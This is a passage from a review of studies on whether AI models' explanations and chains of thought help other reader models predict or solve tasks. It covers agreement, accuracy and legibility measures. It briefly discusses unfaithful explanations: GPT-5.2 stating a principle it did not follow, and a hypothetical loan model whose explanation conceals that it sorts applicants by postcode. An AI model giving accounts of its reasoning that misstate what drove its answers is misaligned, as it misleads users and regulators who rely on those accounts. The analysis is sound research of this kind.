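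If the five readers' errors were independent, all five would miss the same question about 0.03% of the time, given their accuracies. The actual rate is some 200 times higher or more, so readers from different developers share many of their errors. The explanations did not cause all of these errors. The definition doesn't require that the readers would have been right without the explanation, and no reader can reliably predict a target that answers partly at random. The 5% to 15% is therefore best read as an upper limit on how often an explanation deceives all five.

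Still, the example shows that a false explanation can transfer perfectly. All five readers understood GPT-5.2's stated principle and applied it correctly, but GPT-5.2 did not follow it. Comparing the readers' predictions with GPT-5.2's actual answers exposed the problem, which adding a sixth reader would not have done.

### A second reader for another task

Hong and Roth compared two readers on a different task and found a larger difference between them. Their target models answered questions about short Wikipedia passages or replied that the passage did not contain the answer, and the reader predicted the target's answer to a second question on each passage (1,204 pairs in all). GPT-5-mini read the explanations of all three targets, while DeepSeek-R1 read only those of Llama-3-8B.

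They tested six types of explanation. Two came from Llama: its chain of thought and a brief justification written after answering. The other four were based on an attribution method that identified which parts of the passage most influenced the answer. The reader saw the most influential sentence, the most influential word, both together, or a fluent paraphrase by another model. The table shows how much each type raised the share of exactly correct predictions, and how often the two readers agreed with each other once they had the explanation.

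| Explanation of Llama's answer | Gain, GPT-5-mini (points) | Gain, DeepSeek-R1 (points) | Same prediction | Agreed on whether Llama would answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | 24.0 | 17.9 | 52.7% | 77.4% |
| Key sentence | 16.9 | 3.9 | 28.6% | 40.3% |
| Key sentence and word | 8.9 | 3.9 | 35.9% | 43.9% |
| Justification after answering | 3.2 | 1.6 | 35.2% | 48.3% |
| Fluent paraphrase | 1.7 | 0.6 | 14.2% | 16.9% |
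| Key word | −0.3 | −0.1 | 31.9% | 42.8% |

The six types rank in the same order for both readers, although second and third place are practically tied for DeepSeek-R1. How much of the gain carries over depends on the type. With DeepSeek-R1 as the reader, the chain of thought kept three quarters of its gain and the key sentence less than a quarter. Hong and Roth report gains without the underlying accuracies, so we can't tell how much of the drop reflects a different starting accuracy.

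The last column suggests another cause. Whether Llama would answer at all is a yes-or-no question, so two readers who decided by coin toss would agree half the time. These two agreed less often than that on every type except the chain of thought, so they must have leaned in opposite directions. For the paraphrases, Hong and Roth found that DeepSeek-R1 predicted "no answer" much more often than GPT-5-mini. The prompts they print include both questions and Llama's first answer but not the passage, so a reader has to guess from general knowledge or assume that there is no answer. Two readers can understand the same sentence equally well and still make different predictions because one is more willing to guess.

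The missing passage in Hong and Roth's study may also explain why the two studies disagree about chains of thought. For the Qwen 3 targets, Mayne and colleagues found that the explanations written for users helped three readers more than the chains of thought did. The chains of thought averaged 722 words against 135 for the explanations, but the readers already had the full record of each patient or employee, so the extra length could add fewer new facts. In Hong and Roth's study, both kinds of text were about 20 to 35 words long, and readers could learn what was in the passage from a chain of thought. Even a key sentence picked at random from the passage raised GPT-5-mini's score for Llama by 4.5 points.

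### How much of the help is about the target?

If much of the benefit comes from facts about the case, another model's explanation should work nearly as well as the target's own. Both studies tested this. Hong and Roth gave GPT-5-mini each target's chain of thought and had it predict all three targets. The figures are gains in percentage points.

| Chain of thought by | Predicting Llama | Predicting Mistral | Predicting Qwen |
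|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 24.0 | 16.3 | 20.1 |
| Mistral | 19.0 | 18.4 | 21.8 |
| Qwen | 22.8 | 17.4 | 22.3 |

The top row's drop from 24.0 points to an average of 18.2 overstates how much of Llama's text is specific to Llama, because the gains for Mistral are low whichever model wrote the text. Mistral's chain of thought helps predict the other two targets more than it helps predict Mistral. Comparing within columns is fairer because the target stays the same and only the writer changes. The target's own text always gives the largest gain, but the other models' text retains 87% of that gain for Llama, 92% for Mistral and 94% for Qwen.

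None of these results measure transfer between readers, because GPT-5-mini was the only reader. Changing the target shows what a text is about, but finding out which models can use the text requires changing the reader. A chain of thought full of facts about the passage could help GPT-5-mini predict any target and still be useless to a model that cannot follow it or already has the passage.

When Mayne and colleagues swapped explanations between families, they used only readers from outside the families of both the target and the writer, so the results can't be due to readers doing better with a familiar style. The target's own explanation was better in all five families, by 1.7 to 4.3 points of normalised gain, and the replacements retained 88% to 95% of the benefit. Hong and Roth found almost the same range with different tasks, targets and readers.

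The remaining 5% to 12% is small, but readers unrelated to the target can use it. In one case, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted a saleswoman would soon leave her job. GPT-5.2's main reason was that she had just joined the company. Claude cited her low pay and junior post, given her age and degree. In the related question, she had a higher degree and had been at the company for three to five years. GPT-5.2 now predicted she would stay, while Claude still predicted she would leave. All five readers predicted each model's answer correctly when given that model's own explanation, and incorrectly when given the other's.

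The source of this extra information is less clear. The targets may be able to observe some of their own reasoning. In an online summary of the study, Mayne, Kang and colleagues mention the simpler possibility that a model learns facts about its own behaviour during training. Either would give the reader information that an outsider's explanation lacks.

### Tests in which explanations helped hardly any reader

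Three years earlier, the same kind of experiment had found almost no benefit from explanations, so there was little to transfer. *ALMANACS* (Mills, Su and colleagues, 2023) is a benchmark of yes-or-no questions on twelve topics related to AI safety, such as moral dilemmas, hiring and requests for harmful help. The targets were two small open models, Flan-Alpaca and Vicuna, and the reader, GPT-4, estimated how likely each target was to answer yes. The benchmark measures error with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 when the estimated probabilities are exactly right and grows as they get worse.

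Without explanations, GPT-4's error was 0.10 when predicting Flan-Alpaca and 0.08 when predicting Vicuna. With each of four types of explanation, including the predicted model's own account of its answer and lists of influential words, the error was between 0.08 and 0.10. No type reliably improved the predictions.

GPT-4 could use explanations when they contained useful information. When Mills and colleagues replaced the target with a simple formula, a rough description of it in words cut GPT-4's error from 0.54 to 0.30, and the exact weights cut it to 0.16. This suggests that the models' own explanations were at least part of the problem. They tended to discuss the details of one scenario without indicating what would happen in others. One of Vicuna's explanations began with a disclaimer that an AI language model could not make ethical decisions, although Vicuna had just given an answer.

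Mills and colleagues also tested two other readers on three of the topics. GPT-4-Turbo did not benefit significantly from any type of explanation either. GPT-3.5-Turbo, the weakest of the three readers, predicted Vicuna slightly better with Vicuna's own explanations, with an error of 0.12 instead of 0.15. GPT-4's error was 0.09 without any explanations. GPT-3.5-Turbo was also the only reader that did clearly worse with explanations that showed a similar question with a different answer, which raised its error for Vicuna from 0.15 to 0.18.

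Later studies changed several things at once, so the better results of 2026 have no single cause. In *ALMANACS*, the reader saw ten other questions with the target's answers and explanations, then predicted the target's answer to a new question that often contained unfamiliar details. Mayne and colleagues' readers saw one question and its explanation, then predicted the answer in a case that differed in one or two features. They therefore had less evidence of the target's behaviour, and the explanation applied more directly to the new case. *ALMANACS* also selected questions on which a simple statistical model predicted the targets badly. The targets of 2026 were mostly far more capable, but size alone cannot explain the better results, because Gemma 3 4B is about as small as Flan-Alpaca and had the highest normalised gain.

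Newer models do not guarantee a benefit either. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) tested explanations of odd behaviour and mistakes in response to open-ended prompts, using five readers ranging from Gemma-3-12B to Claude Opus 4.8. The explanations came from two Qwen models, with 8 billion and 397 billion parameters, neither specially trained to explain itself. They did not improve the readers' predictions. A model that judges a loan or a diagnosis can usually name some factors that matter, and most readers can apply them to the next case. When a model makes a strange mistake, it may be unable to identify the cause, and then its explanation won't help even a better reader.

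## Do shared explanations lead different models to the same answers?

Models agree much more often when they work from the same chain of thought, but they do not always get more answers right. Pal and colleagues tested this by having reader models solve problems themselves rather than predict a target model's output.

### The experiment

Pal and colleagues used five reasoning models, which write a chain of thought before they answer. The smallest is Nvidia's Nemotron-Research-Reasoning-Qwen-1.5B (NRR), with 1.5 billion parameters. The others are OpenThinker-7B, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, QwQ-32B and DAPO-Qwen-32B. At least three of the five build on Alibaba's Qwen models, so the group is less varied than it looks. All five served as both writers and readers.

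A reasoning model writes its chain of thought between two markers, so the text is easy to replace. The researchers gave a model the problem, filled in its thinking section, closed the section and let the model answer. They compared leaving the section empty with inserting the model's own chain of thought, another model's, or one that several models wrote together. They first used OpenAI's o4-mini to remove any stated answers from the chains of thought to limit leakage.

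The first task came from MedCalc-Bench, a collection of medical calculations. Each question includes a patient note and asks for a clinical value, such as a risk score. In the second task, Instruction Induction, a model receives five inputs with their outputs and has to produce the instruction that connects them. In one version, the input is a list of words and the output is the number of consonants in the word with the most vowels. Pal and colleagues used 100 medical questions and 20 kinds of instruction, 12 of which they wrote themselves, with five examples of each kind.

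### Consistency and accuracy

*Accuracy* is the share of answers that are right. *Consistency* is how often two readers give the same answer after reading the same text:

consistency = pairs of readers with the same answer / all pairs of readers

The result is an average over all questions, and five readers form ten pairs per question. The formula doesn't use the correct answer, so consistency can rise while accuracy falls. Suppose three readers, A, B and C, calculate two risk scores, first alone and then with a shared text that counts one risk factor twice in the first question. The numbers are invented.

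| | Correct | A alone | B alone | C alone | A with text | B with text | C with text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question 1 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Question 2 | 7 | 7 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 7 | 5 |

Without the text, the readers get three of six answers right (50% accuracy), and one of the six pairs agrees (17% consistency). With the text, they get two right (33%), but four pairs agree (67%).

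In the real experiment, consistency between two models on the medical questions rose from 25% to 66% when both read the same explanation. A single model agreed with itself only about 20% to 50% of the time when it answered from different chains of thought of its own.

On Instruction Induction, consistency rose from 54% to 62% with the jointly written text. These percentages are similarity scores, because the answers are sentences and two good ones rarely match word for word. Pal and colleagues used BERTScore, which measures how similar two texts are with a language model and gives partial credit. On the same scale, the readers' average accuracy was 55% without a text and between 57% and 61% with a text from another model. The effects are clearer on the medical questions, where answers either match or don't.

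### Which texts helped which readers

The table shows how many of the 100 medical questions each reader answered correctly. The last column, calculated from the others, is the average change for the four readers that did not write the text.

| Chain of thought by | NRR | OpenThinker | GPT-OSS | QwQ | DAPO | Change for other readers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody (empty) | 10 | 18 | 45 | 36 | 38 | |
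| NRR (1.5B) | 14 | 15 | 24 | 30 | 34 | −8.5 |
| OpenThinker (7B) | 21 | 24 | 26 | 26 | 25 | −7.8 |
| GPT-OSS (20B) | 26 | 44 | 43 | 40 | 44 | +13.0 |
| QwQ (32B) | 34 | 37 | 39 | 38 | 37 | +9.0 |
| DAPO (32B) | 31 | 40 | 39 | 40 | 41 | +10.3 |

Accuracy rose in 10 of the 20 pairings of a reader with another model's text and fell in the other 10. OpenThinker went from 18 correct answers with an empty thinking section to 44 with GPT-OSS's text, a normalised gain of 0.32. GPT-OSS fell from 45 correct answers to 24 with NRR's text, a normalised gain of −0.38. Explanations had helped far more consistently when the task was to predict a target model.

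With 100 questions, each figure in the table has a standard error of up to five points, so the smaller changes may be due to chance. The two changes just described are three to four standard errors, even without a paired analysis. Eleven of the 20 changes are at least 10 points, and seven of those are gains.

The readers' scores also moved towards the writer's own. OpenThinker gets 24 questions right with its own chain of thought. With that text, all five readers scored between 21 and 26, compared with 10 to 45 without it. With QwQ's text, they scored between 34 and 39, close to QwQ's own 38. NRR's text had less influence on the two largest readers, which kept most of their accuracy.

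GPT-OSS did best when given no text, and even its own chain of thought did not help. A model can still work through the problem in its answer when its thinking section is empty, so the first row probably includes some reasoning. A reader that already works well alone has little accuracy to gain from another model's steps and can lose a lot. Pal and colleagues report on their project page that no method improves accuracy for all pairs of models.

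### Shared wrong answers

The accuracy figures set a lower limit on how often the readers agreed on a wrong answer. No shared text in the main experiment gave the five readers an average accuracy above 41%, even with the stated answers left in, so two readers can both have been right at most 41% of the time. With a consistency of 66%, they must have given the same wrong answer at least 25% of the time. Without a shared text, they gave the same answer, right or wrong, 25% of the time.

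*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models often chose the same wrong answer even without reading a shared explanation, especially if they were accurate or came from the same developer. But these shared tendencies cannot explain an increase in shared mistakes that appears only when the same models read the same explanation.

In *Evaluating Inter-Model Reasoning Transfer*, Aggarwal, Mishra and Awekar (2026) argue that agreement on wrong answers is better evidence that a text has influenced its reader than agreement on right ones. Two models may both answer correctly because each already knew the answer, but they are unlikely to make the same unusual mistake by coincidence. The researchers gave chains of thought by four models to seven reader models and measured how often a reader reached the writer's conclusion, right or wrong. The average was about 96% on two sets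 of arithmetic problems, 82% on science questions and 81% on common-sense questions. The writers were told to end with their answer, so some of this agreement may be copying. Even so, Mistral-7B reached the writer's conclusion on only 42% of the science questions and 33% of the common-sense ones, while every other reader did so on at least 77% of each.

Aggarwal and colleagues conclude that reliable transfer is not a sign of quality, because a text that reliably leads readers to a good conclusion will lead them to a bad one just as reliably. The medical results support this. OpenThinker's text had a strong and similar effect on all its readers, and the effect was harmful for three of the other four. The text helped only when its reasoning was better than the reader's own. However, models do not always follow the reasoning they are given. In *Off-Trajectory Reasoning*, Li and Goyal (2025)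 interrupted models with reasoning about a different problem, and on mathematics questions they could all solve, the models recovered about 75% of the time.

Agreement can still be useful evidence if it lasts. Cheng and colleagues showed readers more and more of another model's solution to competition mathematics problems and had them answer at each step. Accepting the first answer that two readers shared gave an accuracy 27 points below the writer's. Waiting until four readers gave the same answer at two steps in a row raised accuracy to 1.5 points above the writer's. In 92% of those cases, the text had already stated the correct answer. The readers' agreement was reliable mainly because the writers were accurate, solving 70% to 84% of these problems.

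### Wrong answers that may be right

Some of the shared "wrong" answers on the medical task may be correct, because the benchmark contains many errors. *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (Ye, Tawfik and colleagues, 2025) estimates that at least 27% of the test answers are wrong or impossible to work out from the patient's note. Physicians recalculated 50 of the most doubtful cases and agreed with the official answer in 20% of them. *MedCalc-Bench Doesn't Measure What You Think* (Krohn-Grimberghe, 2026) traces one error to a misspelt word in the benchmark's code. Because of the misspelling, a score for chronic illnesses gives no points for liver disease, so a model that counts the disease correctly is marked wrong.

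Pal and colleagues repeated their analysis on a corrected version of the benchmark and found the same pattern of consistency. This is weak reassurance, since consistency compares readers with each other and does not use the official answers. The corrections could therefore change the accuracy table considerably without affecting consistency. Errors in the benchmark also weaken the lower limit of 25% for shared wrong answers, which depends on the official answers being right.

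### What the medical texts may have supplied

Medical calculations require the right formula, which a shared text can provide. When Krohn-Grimberghe added the formula and its scoring rules to the prompt, the accuracy of GLM-4.6V, a mid-range model, rose from 52% to 81.5%, and that of GLM-4.7 rose from 36% to 85.5% on a smaller set of questions. Further instructions on how to reason made almost no difference. GPT-OSS's text helped OpenThinker answer 26 more questions, and much of that benefit may also have come from formulas that OpenThinker could not produce on its own.

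This would also explain why readers agree even when they are wrong. Several of the formulas have more than one version, such as the 2009 and 2021 versions of a common equation for kidney function. Each reader uses the version it learned unless they are all given the same text, in which case they all use the writer's version, even if the benchmark uses a different one.

The scoring may add to the effect. *MedCalc-Bench* (2024) accepts an answer from an equation if it is within 5% of the official value and requires exact matches only for rule-based scores and dates. Pal and colleagues report exact matching for the whole medical task, which means that readers that use the same equation but round differently count as disagreeing. A text that supplies the intermediate results would remove such differences, which could make the rise from 25% to 66% look larger than the change in the readers' reasoning.

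Giving some readers only the formula would separate these possibilities. If they agreed with each other as often and improved as much as readers who got the whole chain of thought, the rest of the reasoning would have added nothing.

### How well did the answer removal work?

Deleting the stated answers had little effect on most readers but a large effect on the smallest, NRR. With GPT-OSS's complete text, NRR answered 39 questions correctly. It answered 26 correctly after the deletion and 10 without any text, so 13 of the 29 extra correct answers depended on the text stating the answer. By contrast, OpenThinker's score with GPT-OSS's text rose from 40 to 44 after the deletion.

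The readers also scored almost the same as each other when given complete texts. With QwQ's full chain of thought, every reader got 40 or 41 questions right, and QwQ itself got 41. With the answers removed, their scores ranged from 34 to 39. Removing answers reduced the harm from weak writers. QwQ scored 22 with NRR's complete text and 30 with the shortened one.

The deletion may have been incomplete. o4-mini was instructed to remove statements of the final answer and keep every hint exactly as written, but these are hard to separate in a calculation, where a line that adds up five risk factors is a reasoning step that also contains the answer. In the study by Cheng and colleagues, readers that had to answer at once rarely succeeded before the text had stated the result. The medical readers also had to answer after a closed thinking section, yet most did nearly as well after the deletion.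 Either they could finish the last step themselves, which is plausible for short calculations, or part of the answer was still in the text. Pal and colleagues therefore looked separately at cases in which the text did not mention the readers' answer, and found that the readers still converged on the same answers, both right and wrong.

### Writing an explanation with several models

If a model's chain of thought contains quirks that make it hard for other models to use, one that several models write together might transfer better. Pal and colleagues tested this with a method that builds a chain of thought one short passage at a time. Some models, the generators, read the problem and the text so far, and each proposes a next sentence of at most 15 tokens (words or parts of words). Another model, the evaluator, picks the sentence that best matches its own predictions. That sentence joins the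 text, and the process repeats until a generator ends the chain of thought or the text reaches its maximum length.

The evaluator measures surprise by *perplexity*. If it assigns the tokens of a sentence the probabilities p₁ to pₘ, then

perplexity = exp(−(1/m) × Σ log pᵢ)

A sentence in which every token had a probability of 1/4 has a perplexity of 4, and one in which every token had a probability of 1/20 has a perplexity of 20. The evaluator would choose the first, so the method favours conventional sentences without checking whether they are true.

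The jointly written texts improved consistency more than accuracy. On the medical task, agreement was highest when GPT-OSS was the evaluator. Readers averaged between 38% and 40% accuracy with texts from three combinations of models, compared with 39% with GPT-OSS's text alone. On Instruction Induction, the best combination used GPT-OSS as a generator, a role that lowered agreement on the medical task.

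Three of the five readers also helped to produce the joint text when QwQ and DAPO generated the sentences and GPT-OSS selected them. Only one of the ten pairs of readers, NRR and OpenThinker, had no part in producing it. These two answered 39 and 37 questions correctly with the joint text. Their average of 38 is about three points better than with any of the three models' individual texts, which is too small a difference to rule out chance.

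Pal and colleagues found that pairs of readers agree more when one of them wrote the text. Models from the same family seem to have a similar advantage. *Reasoning Relay* (2025) had models continue each other's unfinished mathematical reasoning and found that this worked better within a family than across families. *CoT-X* (2025) found the same pattern among eight DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 models. Averaging agreement over all pairs in a group where most models share a Qwen base may therefore overstate how much unrelated readers would agree.

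### Training the writer

Reinforcement learning can make a model's chains of thought lead reader models to agree more, even when it isn't training for agreement. Pal and colleagues trained two small models on MedCalc-Bench, rewarding correct answers, and gave the models' chains of thought from before and after training to the same five reader models.

| Writer | Writer's own accuracy | Readers' average accuracy | Readers' consistency |
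|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, before | 11% | 30% | 11% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, after | 18% | 29% | 39% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, before | 12% | 25% | 25% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, after | 45% | 44% | 46% |

For the DeepSeek model, consistency more than tripled after training, while the readers' accuracy stayed flat. The readers agreed 11% of the time with its original texts, compared with 25% with no text, perhaps because each reader took something different from the texts. With the trained model's texts, they agreed 39% of the time but were right only 29% of the time, so at least a quarter of their agreement was on answers marked wrong.

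Training the Llama model improved every measure. Readers given its texts then averaged 44% accuracy, slightly more than with texts from any of the five larger or more specialised models in the main experiment. A model with three billion parameters can therefore write useful text for readers ten times its size if it has learned the task. Some of what it learned may be specific to the benchmark, such as which version of a formula the official answers use. Ye and colleagues found that a model trained on recalculated answers outperformed one trained on the originals by 13.5 points on cases that physicians had labelled, so training on the original answers seems to teach some of their errors. A reader that follows the trained model's text could repeat those errors.

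Pal and colleagues also asked 15 computer science and healthcare researchers to rate chains of thought for clarity and ease of following. The ratings rose more clearly with consistency than with accuracy. The comparison covered only four ways of generating the chains of thought, and the participants rated them without having to use them.

### Solving a problem or explaining a model

The experiment shows that reader models can use another model's solution, but not that the solution explains the behavior of the model that wrote it. Five reader models could all agree about an applicant after reading the loan model's explanation, which mentions only debt and income, even if the loan model actually sorts people by postcode.

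Consistency compares only the readers' answers with each other, so readers can be consistent without reaching the writer's answer. The measure used by Aggarwal and colleagues does compare the reader with the writer, but on the problem that the explanation has just solved. A reader can follow the explanation to its conclusion even if the writer used different reasoning to get there.

Pal and colleagues instead want to know whether the reasoning of advanced models could teach people something new in fields such as science and mathematics. For this purpose, a text should describe the problem rather than one model's habits, and it doesn't matter whether the model reasoned as the text describes. Much of a chain of thought seems to describe the problem, since Hong and Roth could swap in another model's text and keep most of the gain. A regulator who wants to understand the loan model needs the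 small part that describes that model's habits, and a test in which readers only solve the same problem again cannot measure it.

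## Does the size or ability of the reader matter?

A reader's ability strongly affects how much an explanation helps it, but has much less effect on which explanations help most. A regulator that tests a bank's explanations on a small, cheap model can therefore learn which ones are more useful, but not how much a larger model would gain from them. Most of the evidence comes from *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, in which Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito tested how well weak models can use the reasoning of stronger ones. The readers in that study solved problems and did not have to predict a target model.

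### Finishing another model's reasoning

In a study by Roytburg and colleagues, twelve open models each wrote a chain of thought for 7,033 problems: 5,000 from mathematics competitions, 448 graduate-level science questions and 1,585 logic questions from the American law school admission test. The researchers cut each chain off after three sentences, after six, and so on, and gave these prefixes to two weak readers, Microsoft's Phi-3-Mini (3.8 billion parameters) and Meta's Llama-3.2-1B (1 billion). Each reader received the problem with a prefix, continued the chain for up to 1,024 tokens, and answered. The main scores use only chains that had led their writer to the correct answer.

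*First-order transfer utility* is the reader's average accuracy over all prefixes, from the shortest to the complete text. It is high when readers can solve the problem early on and keep getting it right as they see more. On its own, this measure would reward a text that gives away the answer in its first sentence, so there is a second one. *Second-order transfer utility* measures how evenly the readers' first successes are spread along the text. If h(x) is the share of first successes that occur at position x, and K is the number of positions, then

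second-order transfer utility = −Σ h(x) log h(x) / log K

The result is 0 if every first success comes at the same position and 1 if first successes are spread evenly across all positions. The study uses 50 positions, each covering 2% of the text.

In this invented example, three writers each solve four problems, and a reader answers after reading 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% of each text.

| Reader's accuracy after | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% | 100% | First-order | Second-order |
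|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writer who works step by step | 25% | 50% | 50% | 75% | 100% | 60% | 0.86 |
| Writer who gives the answer at once | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Writer who skips to the answer at the end | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 20% | 0 |

With the step-by-step writer, the reader solves one of the four problems after seeing 20% of the explanation, and the others after 40%, 80% and 100%. Its accuracies at the five cutoffs are 25%, 50%, 50%, 75% and 100%, which average 60%. The first successes are split equally among four of the five cutoffs, so the second-order score is log 4 / log 5 = 0.86.

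The second-order score mostly tracks brevity, and its correlation with text length is −0.91. A longer text has more prefixes, which gives the reader more attempts, and on multiple-choice questions some early attempts succeed by luck. A reader that made a new random guess among four options at each of 50 positions would score about 0.57. On the science questions, the six writers whose texts averaged more than 4,000 tokens scored between 0.61 and 0.67, not far above that.

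### Do the most accurate models write the most useful text?

The table gives each writer's averages over the three subjects, calculated from the published results.

| Writer | Accuracy | Length (tokens) | First-order | Second-order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 81% | 1,462 | 43.0% | 0.78 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 76% | 2,141 | 43.6% | 0.76 |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 70% | 4,312 | 61.2% | 0.72 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 70% | 4,767 | 56.9% | 0.68 |
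| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 68% | 3,099 | 43.3% | 0.75 |
| Qwen3-4B | 64% | 3,747 | 47.8% | 0.68 |
| Magistral-Small | 62% | 960 | 41.8% | 0.86 |
| OpenReasoning-32B | 58% | 5,716 | 60.3% | 0.65 |
| Qwen3-8B | 57% | 3,372 | 48.0% | 0.71 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 53% | 696 | 44.0% | 0.90 |
| QwQ-32B | 51% | 3,783 | 52.5% | 0.71 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 49% | 686 | 45.1% | 0.90 |

Accuracy and first-order transfer utility are negatively correlated (−0.39) across the twelve writers. GPT-OSS-120B is the most accurate but ranks eleventh in transfer utility. Kimi-K2-Thinking ranks first in transfer utility, and OpenReasoning-32B ranks second despite being eighth in accuracy. Roytburg and colleagues conclude that current training produces reasoning that works for strong models but is hard for weak ones to follow.

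The correlation is weaker evidence for this than it looks because it pools 36 results, one for each writer in each subject. In mathematics, the writers were most accurate (83% on average) and the readers did worst (45%), while in science the writers were least accurate (50%) and the readers did best (55%). Pooling the subjects therefore produces a negative correlation even if, within each subject, more accurate writers explain no worse than others. Calculated separately for each subject, the correlation is about −0.25 in mathematics, −0.13 in science and −0.06 in logic. With only twelve writers, none of these is distinguishable from zero. The narrow reported confidence interval (−0.42 to −0.36) comes from resampling texts, so it does not show how much the result depends on the choice of writers.

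The researchers also state in one place that they used only problems that all twelve writers had solved, and in another that they used every problem the particular writer had solved. The counts of texts in their appendix fit the second version. If that version is correct, weak writers were tested mainly on easy problems, where readers also do better, and this alone could make weak writers look more helpful. Some of the accuracies are doubtful too. QwQ-32B solved only 40% of the mathematics problems, although Li and Goyal measured it at 80.5% on a set of mathematics benchmarks that includes harder competitions. The limit of 8,192 tokens per answer may have cut off some of its solutions. The data do still support the conclusion that a writer's accuracy is a poor guide to how useful its reasoning will be to a weak reader.

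### Text length and early answers

Longer texts scored higher on first-order transfer utility, with a correlation of 0.68. To check whether the measure captures more than length, Roytburg and colleagues removed the part of each score that length predicts and ranked the writers again. With all subjects pooled, the new ranking correlated with the original at 0.73. The correlation was 0.80 in logic but only 0.41 in mathematics and 0.44 in science, so length may explain much of the original ranking in those two subjects.

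Measuring position by percentage contributes to this. On the science questions, the first tenth of a text averages about 680 tokens for OpenReasoning-32B and 76 for Gemma-3-12B, so the reader gets about nine times as much material from OpenReasoning-32B. The researchers also tried cutting the texts by share of tokens instead of sentences. The ranking stayed similar (0.78 for one reader and 0.80 for the other), but this method doesn't equalise the amount of text either. Comparing the texts at fixed lengths, such as the first 500 tokens, would equalise it.

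A text that states its answer early gives the reader another possible shortcut. The typical text first stated its answer nearly 90% of the way through, but 10% to 16% of texts, depending on the subject, did so in the first half. When the researchers dropped every prefix that already contained the answer, the new ranking of writers correlated with the original at 0.87 in mathematics, 0.61 in science and 0.92 in logic. Most writers kept roughly their old positions in mathematics and logic, but Kimi-K2-Thinking fell from first to sixth in mathematics, from second to ninth in science and from first to fourth in logic, so it owed much of its lead to stating answers early. OpenReasoning-32B then came first in all three subjects, while GPT-OSS-120B remained near the bottom, at twelfth, twelfth and eighth. The answer detector missed about a quarter of the answers in a hand-checked mathematics sample,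 so some of the remaining prefixes probably still contain answers.

### Stable rankings, different gains

Phi-3-Mini and Llama-3.2-1B produced nearly the same ranking of the twelve writers. The correlation was 0.80 in mathematics, 0.96 in science and 0.93 in logic, averaging 0.90. Rankings from a third reader, the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-3-7B, correlated with those from the other two at between 0.80 and 0.96. Changing the subject altered the ranking somewhat more than changing the reader did, with an average correlation of 0.81 between subjects.

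Roytburg and colleagues then tried stronger readers, some on smaller sets of problems. The third column shows how much better each reader did without any text than the average of Phi-3-Mini and Llama-3.2-1B. The next two columns show first-order transfer utility with the least and the most useful writer.

| Reader | Problems | Lead without text (points) | This reader's scores | Phi-3-Mini's scores | Rank correlation with Phi-3-Mini |
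|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 151 mathematics | 4.9 | 71–96% | 49–75% | 0.83 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 151 mathematics | 53.1 | 62–85% | 49–75% | 0.92 |
| Qwen3-4B, text in its thinking section | 151 mathematics | 63.8 | 83–98% | 49–75% | 0.74 |
| Qwen3-4B, text in its answer | 151 mathematics | 47.0 | 78–97% | 49–75% | 0.79 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 448 science | 12.4 | 67–84% | 51–73% | 0.81 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 448 science | 28.4 | 74–92% | 51–73% | 0.81 |
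| Qwen2.5-14B | 301 logic | 13.2 | 61–75% | 44–61% | 0.93 |

Llama-3.3-70B shows rank transfer without level transfer. The writers rank in almost the same order for it as for Phi-3-Mini (0.92), but their text affects the two readers' scores very differently. On the full set of mathematics problems, the two small readers solve about 21% without help. If that is also true of these 151 problems, Llama-3.3-70B solves about 74% of them alone. Its scores with the writers' text range from 62% to 85%, so the least useful writer would lower its score by 12 points and the most useful would raise it by 11. Phi-3-Mini gains between 28 and 54 points from the same writers.

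These gains are rough estimates, because each score averages over both very short prefixes and complete texts, and the 1,024-token limit may restrict a strong reader more than a weak one. But the pattern matches Pal and colleagues' experiment, where the smallest reader improved with every text and the reader that did best on its own often got worse.

A reader's unaided accuracy does not fully determine how much it gains from another model's reasoning either. Phi-3-Mini and the smaller Llama-3.2-1B both solved about a fifth of the mathematics problems alone, but they averaged 53% and 36%, respectively, when continuing other models' reasoning.

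Writers benefit modestly from belonging to the same model family as the reader. When Qwen2.5-14B replaced Phi-3-Mini as the reader in mathematics, scores rose by an average of 33 points for the four writers built on Qwen models and 24 points for the other eight. The Qwen writers moved up the rankings by an average of two places in mathematics, one in science and half a place in logic. A regulator that used Qwen2.5-14B as the reader to compare suppliers would slightly favour those that use Qwen models.

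Wang, Xue and colleagues (2026) found in *Truncated Reasoning Under a Budget* that readers of different ability perform more similarly when they share a text. Seven models reasoned about multiple-choice questions from five benchmarks until the researchers stopped them after a fixed number of tokens. One reader was Jev, a model that picks an option without writing anything. The other was OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, which picked an option in one mode and wrote a short answer in another. The readers saw the question and roughly the last 1,000 tokens of the reasoning.

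| Reader | Question only | After 500 tokens | After 1,500 tokens | Gain at 1,500 (points) | Normalised gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 68.0% | 73.9% | 75.8% | 7.8 | 0.24 |
| Luna, picks an option | 54.2% | 67.2% | 72.9% | 18.7 | 0.41 |
| Luna, writes an answer | 55.2% | 67.0% | 72.5% | 17.3 | 0.39 |

Jev had the best unaided accuracy and gained the least, even after normalising. In Mayne and colleagues' study, stronger readers also gained fewer points than weaker ones. Some of the convergence in the table is artificial, because when a writer finished within the 1,500-token limit, its own answer counted for every reader. On questions where the limit cut the writer off, Jev still led Luna by 6 to 7 points, about twice its lead across all questions.

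The writers' own accuracy was an approximate ceiling for the reader's. On a set of very hard medical questions, Jev rose from 32.2% to 49.9%, and the writers scored 48.9% when they could finish reasoning. On an easier medical set, Jev rose from 88.6% to 95.0%, compared with 95.1% for the writers. A strong reader may therefore gain little simply because it is already close to the writer's level, and a better writer might still help it.

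### Can weak readers spot wrong reasoning?

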